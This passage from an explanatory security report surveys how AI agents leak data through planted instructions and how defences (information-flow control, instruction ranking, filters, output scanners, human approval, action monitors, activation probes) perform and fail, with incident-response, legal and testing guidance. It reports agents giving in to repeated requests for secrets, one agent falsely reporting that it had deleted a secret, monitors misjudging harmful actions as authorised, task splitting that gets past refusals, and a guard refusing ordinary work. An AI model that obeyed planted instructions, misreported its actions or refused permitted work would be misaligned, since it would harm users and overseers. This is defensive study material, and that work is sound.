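*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write programs that cover whatever might appear there. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks, and any one run used only about half of each program. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

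Other work applies information-flow control to more kinds of agent. *SPA* covers agents that keep working across several requests, and *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents. *APPA* adds rules that let an agent recover after it has read untrusted data. OpenAI already offers Lockdown Mode and its link check to customers, whereas the results for CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia come from benchmarks. Benchmarks can test whether the checks work, but not whether a company's staff would keep thousands of labels correct.

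### What the guarantee depends on

The software can enforce only the labels it has. If it takes a file's permitted readers from the drive's sharing settings, and someone has shared a confidential file with anyone who has the link, the file's label allows everyone to read it. The software would then let the office assistant send the file to a stranger. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. This can be too strict, because the sender may have shared the same information more widely.

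Policies can also be wrong. *SPA* notes that when developers write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee holds only if every policy is correct and complete. Tallam and Miller expect this to be difficult in organisations with hundreds of connected services, where rules may be duplicated or inconsistent. A uniform rule about recipients is easier to check but can't express as many exceptions.

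CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user's request and the tools are trustworthy. The link that Varonis used against Atlassian Rovo broke this assumption by entering the attacker's text as the user's request. The planner would treat that text as trusted and write a program to carry it out. If the mail policy allowed any transfer the user had requested, the data would leak. A malicious tool description would cause a similar problem. Designers therefore have to label text by who wrote it, even when it arrives in the user's message box.

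Information can also leak through which actions an agent takes. Suppose an agent sends a supplier a fixed refusal if a confidential file shows that the company has chosen a competitor. An employee wrote the message, and it contains nothing from the file, so it passes a check of its text. But the supplier can infer the decision from whether the refusal arrives. If an outsider can distinguish $n$ possible outcomes, the agent's choice of action can reveal up to $\log_2 n$ bits. Here there are two outcomes, so the limit is one bit.

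Denning called this an implicit flow. The 1976 model allows a conditional step only if the class of the condition may flow to every destination the step writes to. Under that rule, the software would block the refusal. Explicit secrecy covers only direct flows, so it would allow the refusal. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because a full one would essentially bar an agent from any publicly visible action after it had read a secret. Neither Denning's model nor explicit secrecy covers signals such as how long a program takes to run.

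Outsiders may also influence which actions an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can use misleading items on a web page to steer a prewritten program into a branch that suits them, but can't add a new one. A policy is harder to write for these agents because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

Useful work often requires exceptions to the rules. Declassification lets data go to more people than its label allows, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse the whole email, so that one approval replaces ten. But if the user endorses a hostile email, the planner will treat all of its instructions as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether private data may be shared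 depends on the situation, and they preferred to have the user asked about each transfer.

Their mail rule permits a message if every recipient may read the data. It also makes an exception if the decision to send came from a trusted context, which lets an employee share a confidential file on purpose. But suppose the employee tells the assistant to send the supplier "whatever file they asked for". The decision to send and the recipient are both trusted, but the supplier's email determines the file. Unless the policy also requires the choice of file to be trusted, the supplier could ask for a confidential one and receive it.

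Each yes-or-no answer from untrusted text can double a planner's possible courses of action, so ten answers give it up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Designers who allow such answers should limit how many can affect a task, and check the recipient and data of each transfer separately.

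## Model training, filters, human approval and monitoring

Information-flow rules leave gaps, so companies also use controls that make a leak less likely but don't rule it out. Each control depends on a judgement about text or behaviour, and some of those judgements will be wrong.

| Control | What it examines | What it decides | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | The whole context | Which instructions the model follows | False information that contains no instruction |
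| Filter on incoming content | One email, page or tool result | Whether the text reaches the model | Attacks unlike its training examples |
| Scanner on outgoing data | One message, link or reply | Whether the data may leave | Confidential data with no recognisable pattern |
| User confirmation | A short description of one action | Whether the action goes ahead | Harm that the description doesn't reveal |
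| Action monitor | The user's requests and the agent's tool calls | Whether an action fits the request | Harmful actions that the user seems to have authorised |
| Internal-activity monitor | Numbers inside the model as it works | Whether a disclosure is about to happen | Whether the disclosure is permitted |

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the sources, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and tool. The system message comes from the model's provider, and the developer is whoever built the application. A stranger's email reaches the office assistant as a tool result, so its instructions have the lowest priority.

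Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, starting from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one response remains} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one.

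Taken literally, this rule would not stop the office assistant's leak, because the employee's request for a summary doesn't conflict with the stranger's request for a file. Training also has to teach the model that tool results have no authority to give new instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies this standard. Ranking instructions doesn't help with a forged address, because the address is a false fact rather than an instruction.

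Guo and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on tasks that pair a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a program that checks the reply. During training, a second model writes a message that conflicts with the instruction, tries it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revises it. GPT-5 Mini earns a reward for replies that obey the high-priority instruction. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because the model could otherwise earn rewards by refusing too much.

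The training raised the average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks before the training and 11.7 per cent after it. Their success rate fell to 7.1 per cent when the same model also checked each reply for violations. The drawback was a small drop in how much users would like the model's answers, from 0.46 to 0.40 on OpenAI's measure.

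McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system's instructions over the user's in 84.6 per cent of cases, but the user's instructions over those in a tool result in only 69.6 per cent. The second figure is the relevant one for planted content, though it probably understates resistance to leaks, because the models were better at protecting data and refusing unauthorised tool calls than at keeping their answers in the right form. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models trust tools because tool results are usually reliable in training.

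### Filters on incoming content

An input filter is usually a small classifier that scores each email, page or tool result before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the system withholds the text or asks a person. Filters are popular because a company can add one without changing the model or the agent.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen filters on the text that agents receive. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, to collect results that were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks and replayed the calls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows four of the filters, and its last three columns give the share of attacks each one caught when its threshold allowed 1 per cent false alarms.

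| Filter | False alarms on AgentDojo at the default threshold | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on more than a thousand complete BIPIA examples, which explains its high score on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it did include agent-style text. A published score may therefore show only that a test resembles the filter's training data, so companies should test filters on their own mail and tool results.

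Filters also wrongly block harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a filter with a near-perfect score on a standard test still blocked about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate for ordinary mail should be lower. But a company's security team, which regularly discusses attacks, might see a rate close to a third.

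Both studies used fixed attacks. An attacker who adapts to a particular filter would get more messages past it.

### What a 95 per cent filter does in a year

The office assistant receives about 50 outside messages a day, or 18,250 over 365 days. Suppose that 52 of them are hostile, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It catches about 49 attacks and misses two or three. It also flags about 182 of the 18,198 harmless messages, so the share of its alarms that are real is

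$$\frac{52 \times 0.95}{52 \times 0.95 + 18{,}198 \times 0.01} = \frac{49.4}{231.4} \approx 21\%$$

The filter classifies about 99 per cent of messages correctly, yet about four in five of its alarms are false. This is because the base rate, the share of messages that are hostile, is low. If only five hostile messages arrived in a year, fewer than 3 per cent of the alarms would be real.

Planted instructions are much rarer on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found them on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 124,000. The search used known phrases, so it will have missed instructions with unusual wording. At the measured rate, the same filter would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real one.

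The company has to decide what happens to the 231 flagged messages. If the filter hides them from the assistant, the assistant misses a harmless message about every two days. The employee can still read it in the mailbox, so the result is a missing line in a summary or a late reply.

The alternative is to ask the employee about each one, which is less than one question per working day. But most of the questions would be false alarms, and the employee would learn to say yes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, people refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the employee did no better, about 43 of the 49 detected attacks would go through. Including the undetected ones, 45 of the 52 hostile messages would reach the model, compared with two or three with blocking.

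Blocking is therefore the better default for incoming mail, as long as the employee can choose to release a blocked message. The assistant could also read flagged messages in a session with no outbound channel. Blocking works less well for outgoing messages, because a wrongly blocked reply to a supplier may delay work that only the employee can judge.

A check also gives fewer false alarms when it covers only risky decisions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example of 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of harmless interactions. If attacks make up 0.1 per cent of interactions, 8.3 per cent of the defence's interventions are justified, compared with 47.6 per cent if attacks make up 1 per cent.

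A filter still helps when the model itself resists most attacks. If each hostile message that reaches the assistant has a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak, the filter cuts the yearly chance of a leak from about 41 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. This assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. An attacker who finds a message that works on both is much more likely to cause a leak.

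### Scanners for sensitive data in outputs

An output scanner checks what the assistant is about to send. It may look for card numbers, the standard formats of passwords and keys, or exact copies of labelled files. If it finds a match, it can block the message, remove the data or ask the user. It doesn't need to recognise the attack, so it can also catch the assistant's own mistakes.

A scanner's main weakness is that it can miss confidential information with no fixed form. It can recognise an access key, but a sentence about the price a company will accept looks like any other sentence. The scanner also has to cover every outbound channel. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studied agents that leaked secrets to other agents, and 44 per cent of one model's leaks were in its ordinary replies. A scanner that examined only tool calls would have missed those leaks.

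A match doesn't prove a leak, because the recipient may be entitled to the data. The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore checks where data is going. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything there.

### Human approval

A person who confirms an action may know things that the software doesn't, such as whether the company works with the recipient. But Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, because testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 89 per cent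 of the same commands.

The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the monitor the default. The exact gap may differ elsewhere, but other studies describe the same habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval.

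Asking less often isn't enough to fix this. In Yan's study of permission rules, people who had written their own rules saw fewer requests about actions outside the task than the other participants, but approved more of them.

The approval request may also lack information the person needs. In 31 of the file reports, the request showed a command without explaining its effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain enough information to judge it. "Send this reply to the supplier?" looks harmless if the employee can't see that the reply draws on a confidential file. A better request would show the recipient, the files used in the message, and whether an outside email prompted it.

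People are more critical of larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A company could ask the employee to approve a plan that names the recipients and files, and then use software to enforce that plan. Restricting the agent's environment also reduces the number of permission prompts, by 84 per cent when commands run in a sandbox, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

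Attackers may eventually target the human reviewer too. Franklin and colleagues expect traps that make an agent produce output that tires or reassures the reviewer into approving a harmful action.

### Monitoring what the agent does

An action monitor replaces the human approver with software, which avoids approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Before the agent takes a risky action, a second model examines the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers withhold tool results from this monitor so that planted text can't influence it. They also withhold the agent's explanations, which might persuade the monitor to allow a bad action. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions.

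| Stage | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Simulated data thefts missed | Real unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% of 10,000 | 1.8% of 1,000 | 6.6% of 52 |
| Both checks | 0.4% of 10,000 | 5.7% of 1,000 | 17% of 52 |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the harmful actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate in the last column could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. An employee who tells the office assistant to "sort this out with the supplier" could cause the same kind of error.

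When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system requests human input. A false alarm therefore usually means only that the agent has to retry. But an agent under an attacker's influence gets more than one attempt too, so a company may prefer to stop the session after a single blocked transfer of confidential data. Anthropic later put data exfiltration in a category that the monitor should never approve. It also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the monitor with simulated attacks, and improvements after the first round reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent.

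Other monitors examine an agent's log after the session, which can reveal a leak but not prevent it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested several of these in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. When 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, which asks a general language model whether each action serves the user's goal, did work on the new benchmark. But when it ran on an open model, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would have been real at the 2 per cent attack rate.

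### Detecting a disclosure from internal activity

Raghav's October 2026 study tested whether a monitor can tell that an agent is about to disclose a secret before the agent writes anything. As a language model processes its context, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns them into a score,

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the input, and $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled examples. The monitor raises an alarm if $s$ passes a threshold.

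In each test, one agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, such as a credential for releasing software. A second agent openly asked for the secret over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in. In the office assistant's case, the request would instead be inside an email.

On new runs with the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 model calls that leaked the secret, or 82 per cent. It also flagged 5.5 per cent of calls in runs where the agent never leaked. Because leaks were rare, only 24 per cent of the calls it flagged were real leaks. At a similar flag rate, a commercial monitor that read the conversation without special training caught 10 of the 38 leaks.

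Most of the probe's advantage came from its training examples. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples ranked leaking calls above harmless ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the probe. Companies that rent a model through an online service usually can't see its activations, but they can train a classifier on its text.

The probe flags permitted disclosures as well as leaks. When an agent shared a secret immediately after reading it, the probe flagged at least 97 per cent of cases, even where sharing was allowed. It also gives very little warning, since its predictions of whether a run would ever end in a leak were barely better than chance.

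If every alarm stopped the agent, 59 per cent of the runs without a leak would be interrupted. A stricter threshold would reduce this to about 5 per cent, but would catch only 26 per cent of the runs that leaked. Alarms are therefore more useful for holding a draft for review than for stopping the agent. Raghav recommends a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a program that examines the draft, because a second check of the same input added nothing.

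### Responding to a suspected leak

If a monitor reports that the office assistant has sent a file to an unknown address, the company should act without waiting to learn whether the cause was a trap or a mistake.

1. **Stop outbound actions.** An administrator switches off every outbound channel, including shared documents and images that load automatically. Colleagues' assistants may have received the same email, so the restriction should cover them too. The administrator should suspend the session without deleting it.
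2. **Revoke credentials.** The assistant's own access tokens come first, followed by any password or key in the material it read. Replacing a password unnecessarily costs little compared with leaving a stolen one in use.
3. **Preserve the context and tool log.** Investigators need the employee's request, the outside message, each tool call with its arguments and result, the assistant's memory, and the model version and settings. They should also ask the provider to keep its logs. In ReLeak's image attack, for example, a Microsoft service made the request that carried the data out.
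4. **Establish what was reachable.** The company should separate what the assistant sent, what it read and what it could have read. In the original example, these might be one file, 30 messages and files, and 25,000 records. If the logs are incomplete, the company can't safely assume that the smallest figure is right.
5. **Notify.** The company tells the people and organisations that the law or its contracts require, and corrects the notice if the facts change.

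Before turning the assistant back on, the company should remove the hostile message from every mailbox the assistants can read, and check stored memories and saved documents for copies of its instructions. Otherwise the next routine summary could repeat the leak.

### The 72-hour rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the leak includes personal data. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller. It must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must normally tell the people affected as well. A service provider that handles the data for the controller must report a breach to the controller without undue delay.

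These duties cover accidental disclosure too, so the company can't wait until it has proved that someone planted the email. If it becomes aware of the leak at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, it has until 10 a.m. on Friday to send a notice, which can be incomplete and updated later. It would probably have to send one if a colleague's sick note leaked. These duties wouldn't require notice for an engineering drawing with no personal data, although the company's contract with a customer might.

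The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours, as the law firm CMS explains. An article on the legal site Mondaq adds that companies would have to notify the authority only about breaches likely to cause a high risk. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that, as of 20 August 2026, the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision and the 72-hour rule remained binding. Other EU laws, such as NIS2 on cybersecurity and DORA on financial firms, have their own reporting rules, so one leak may require several notices.

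### Who is liable

It is unsettled how to divide the loss among the operator that deployed the assistant, the model provider and the owner of the site that carried the planted text. The person who planted the text is the obvious defendant, but is often anonymous.

The operator is the easiest party to hold responsible because it chose what the assistant could read and send. As controller, it also can't transfer its GDPR duties to a supplier. But it may have relied on the provider's settings or documentation. EchoLeak worked with Microsoft's default configuration, and one of the ReLeak attacks got through a documented network block. In such cases, the operator has a good argument that the provider should bear some of the loss.

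A provider can reply that it warned its customers. Anthropic, for example, states that its monitor doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Such a warning is a weaker defence if the customer had no practical way to act on it.

Site owners differ in how much control they have over the instructions planted on their pages. In their web survey, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6 per cent of planted instructions to the sites' own operators, 17.6 per cent to outside contributors such as job advertisers, and 1.8 per cent to users' comments. Many of these instructions had purposes other than stealing data, such as discouraging automated readers. A forum would be harder to blame for a visitor's comment than a company for text it wrote itself, unless the forum knew about the comment and left it up.

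Any claim also depends on proving which text caused the leak. Franklin and colleagues warn that accountability is complicated because an agent's output is hard to trace to a particular trap. A company that kept the full context and tool log can replay the task with and without the suspect message. The sent email alone shows little more than that the company's own assistant sent it. Operators should therefore agree with their providers in advance on how long each side keeps logs, how quickly the provider reports flaws, and who pays for an investigation.

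## Testing whether a system leaks

A company can test its controls by attacking its own assistant, using harmless data in place of real secrets. The exposure inventory shows which tasks could leak data, and the test measures how often they do under a particular set of attacks. It also measures how much ordinary work the controls block.

### A test for the office assistant

The test has six steps:

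1. Build a copy of the assistant with the same model, tools, permissions and filters, and connect it to an invented mailbox and drive.
2. Plant markers in the private data. A marker is a unique, harmless item, such as an invented account number, that nobody could produce by coincidence. Each file needs its own marker, so that a leaked one shows where it came from.
3. Set up outside recipients that the testers control, such as a mail address and a web server, and record everything that arrives.
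4. Run ordinary tasks, such as summarising the overnight mail, with no hostile content.
5. Run the same tasks with hostile content in a place where an outsider could put it. Restore the mailbox, drive and memory after every run, so that one run can't affect the next.
6. Count a leak whenever a marker reaches a recipient who should not have it.

A test copy of the system has to include the surrounding software as well as the model, because in cases such as ReLeak, other programs sent the data after the model had finished its reply. Testers should also keep hostile test messages away from any live assistant.

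Testers should count leaks by what the recipient gets, because an agent's own report may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes an agent that reported deleting a secret, although its owner could still see the email containing it in the mailbox. Software can search the received data for markers, but it may miss one that the model has shortened or reworded, so a person should read a sample of what arrived.

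Near misses are worth recording too. Suppose the assistant tries to send a marker in 40 of 300 hostile runs, and the rule on mail recipients blocks all 40. The leak rate is zero, but only because of that rule. If the assistant never tried to send the marker, its own behaviour would give the company a second protection.

An assistant that refuses every request never leaks, so a leak rate means little by itself. Testers should also report the share of tasks completed, with and without hostile content, and the share of clean runs that a control wrongly interrupted. Without these figures, a company might buy a control that its staff would soon switch off. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested MirrorGuard, which watches an agent's screen and reasoning for signs of danger. On 50 difficult tasks, it reduced one open model's rate of harmful outcomes from 100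 to 24 per cent. But it also refused 17 of 36 tasks from a standard test of ordinary computer work.

### AgentDojo and newer benchmarks

AgentDojo, the test suite behind several results in earlier sections, follows a similar procedure. It has 97 user tasks in four settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. Each setting has simulated tools and data, and places where the software can insert an attacker's text. AgentDojo pairs the user tasks with attackers' goals, such as stealing card details, to make 629 security cases.

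It reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. None directly measures false alarms, although a control that stops harmless tasks will lower benign utility.

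Utility under attack can be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's planted text overwrites information the agent needs. In one case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has replaced its details, so no agent could complete the task, however well it resisted the attack. Testers can avoid this problem by adding hostile text to a document without removing anything.

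AgentDojo's leak cases also involve only data in places the attacker already controls, such as a security code in an email, so they don't measure whether an agent will give away other things it has seen. Newer benchmarks are closer to real use. Ding and colleagues' OS-Blind has agents operate a full Ubuntu desktop from screenshots. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines websites with a desktop, so an attack can start on a web page and cause harm on the computer.

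### Leak rates in three 2025 studies

Three studies from 2025 tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. Their rates are therefore out of date, but they still show how much a result depends on the test's design.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) extended AgentDojo's banking tasks to cover any personal data the agent had seen while working. The study combined 16 user tasks with four versions of the attacker's request, each asking for different data. Across six models, attacks typically succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, although the rate reached 40 per cent for Llama 4.

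They then added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48, where attacks succeeded about 15 per cent of the time on average. The earlier figure covers six models, so comparing the two doesn't show that leaks became rarer. Repeating the user's request after each tool call had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but it was much less effective on the full 48.

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested four agents that operate a web browser. They built a travel website, posted instructions in its comments, and asked the agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. The harms they demonstrated ranged from crashing the agent's browser to sending a file from the user's computer to an outside server.

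The demonstrations covered four agents, but the reported success rates of 80 to 100 per cent come from only one, Browser Use, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. The researchers sometimes reworded an attack to suit a new model, so these are rates for attacks that already worked. With so few trials, 16 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent.

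Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used a simple form of the marker method in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*. Their agent had a tool for fetching web pages and a company knowledge base that contained one invented secret. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post containing the attack, and the researchers' server recorded whether the secret arrived. They tried 1,068 versions of the attack once on each of 28 models. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4 per cent of attempts, while six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never did. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

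### When an ordinary request leads to disclosure

In OS-Blind, published in April 2026, the user's instruction always looks harmless, and the danger appears only as the agent works. Of its 300 tasks, 25 concern data exfiltration. A user might ask the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company but not mention that it contains confidential passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked data in 92 per cent of these tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44 per cent.

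In a case like the forwarded document, no outside content induced the transfer, so it is closer to an agent's error or a user's own disclosure and isn't a data-exfiltration trap. The benchmark's 64 phishing tasks are more relevant to traps, since a deceptive page leads the agent to submit personal information. Sonnet failed 75.0 per cent of those tasks and Opus 57.8 per cent. The office assistant's test should include both kinds of task but count them separately, because a warning about planted instructions would help only where outside content induces the leak.

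When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. A test that puts hostile content only in the first message could therefore make an assistant look safer than it is, so some runs should introduce that content only after several harmless steps.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0 per cent of all OS-Blind tasks when it worked alone, and in 92.7 per cent when it worked in a system where one agent divides the work and another carries it out. To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but carried out within the system. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9 per cent of these when given the original instructions again, and in 79.1 per cent when given the same work as a list of small steps. The steps hid the purpose that would have revealed the danger. A good result for a model alone therefore doesn't show that a product that divides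 tasks among several agents is safe.

### Agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* reports a much less controlled test, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and had email accounts, a chat service, stored files and memory that carried over between sessions.

In one case, the researchers planted personal details in the mailbox of an agent's fictional owner. The agent refused to give a non-owner the social security number contained in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted. Another agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Although these requests were open and contained no disguised instructions, they count as outside content because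 they came from people the agents did not serve.

The study aimed to show that such leaks can happen, which takes only one example. It doesn't estimate how often they do. The set-up also didn't follow OpenClaw's own security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The approach is useful to a company because people who are free to improvise find failures that a fixed list of attacks may miss. Testers can then turn each discovery into a repeatable case. In the office assistant's test, for example, they could ask for a marker directly in one case and for the email that contains it in another.

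### Why the rates differ so widely

The published rates run from zero to 100 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the tests themselves.

| Setting | Data within reach | Attempts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 2025 | Personal data seen during the task | Four versions of the request for each task | Any personal item leaked | About 20% for most models |
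| Web browsing, 2025 | Files on the user's computer | 20 for each attack and model | The intended harm occurred | 80–100% |
| Web search, 2025 | A knowledge base with one secret | 1,068 versions, once each | The secret reached the server | 0–72.4%, depending on the model |
| Desktop exfiltration tasks, 2026 | Files and applications on a desktop | Three runs of each task | Harm in at least one run | 44% and 92% for two Claude models |

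What an agent can access limits what any attack on it can achieve. Browser Use runs on the user's own machine and can open local files. OpenOperator, another agent in *Mind the Web*, runs on a remote computer and can't open them, so an attack on those files would fail even if it completely misled the model.

The task and the user's instructions also affect the results. In Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o leaked more often when it looked up account information or handled authorisation than when it made payments. *RedTeamCUA* found that attacks succeeded less often when users gave detailed rather than general instructions. OpenAI's Operator was more likely to post a comment without asking when the user had told it to handle everything alone. The office assistant's test should therefore include the vague requests that busy employees make.

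Even the same model can get very different scores. Ding and colleagues ran two Claude models on OS-Blind and on two other safety benchmarks for agents that operate computers:

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Opus | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Blind | 48.0% | 73.0% |
| VPI-Bench | 44.3% | 65.3% |
| OS-Harm | 9.3% | 9.0% |

Opus looks much safer than Sonnet on the first two benchmarks but no safer on the third, so a single benchmark is a poor basis for choosing between models.

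A low leak rate can also result from incompetence. One open model in the OS-Blind tests, OpenCUA-72B, did less harm than a smaller version in some categories because it lost track of the task, not because it refused. If a company replaced such a model with a more capable one, leaks could increase. This is another reason to report completed tasks alongside leaks.

More attempts give an attacker more chances, so rates based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. OS-Blind counts a task as a failure if any of three runs causes harm. By that rule, Opus failed 144 of the 300 tasks. It failed 89 of them in all three runs and the other 55 in one or two, so its average failure rate for a single run was between 36 and 42 per cent, below the published 48 per cent. In the banking study, choosing the most effective of four attacks for each task raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.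 An attacker who knew the user's name and the model succeeded in 16.8 per cent of cases, compared with 12.7 per cent for one who knew neither.

The definition of a successful attack can affect the results more than any of these factors. Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any personal item leaked. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 93 per cent of cases when the attacker's request left out the password, but never when the request was only for the password. When the request combined a password with one other item, only two of the six models leaked the password itself, GPT-3.5 in 3 of 16 tasks and Llama 4 in 2. A company should use markers that resemble several kinds of data, including plain sentences about its business, and report a leak rate for each kind.

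### System-card results for recent models

AI companies publish the results of their own injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. These results are more recent than the 2025 studies but hard to compare between companies.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. The second figure is the relevant one for the office assistant. Indirect attacks worked 2.87 per cent of the time, roughly 300 times the rate for direct attacks. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

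Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports a 0.41 per cent success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks against Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so the risk depends on whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. If each attempt had a 0.41 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56 per cent of scenarios. The model would be far safer if 0.41 per cent were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded.

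Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is still useful because both scores come from the same test. The same is true of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test, described earlier. But Opus 4.8 scored 2.09 per cent on the coding test and 5.5 per cent on Gray Swan's, so scores from the two tests aren't comparable with each other. OpenAI's 97.13 per cent isn't comparable with either.

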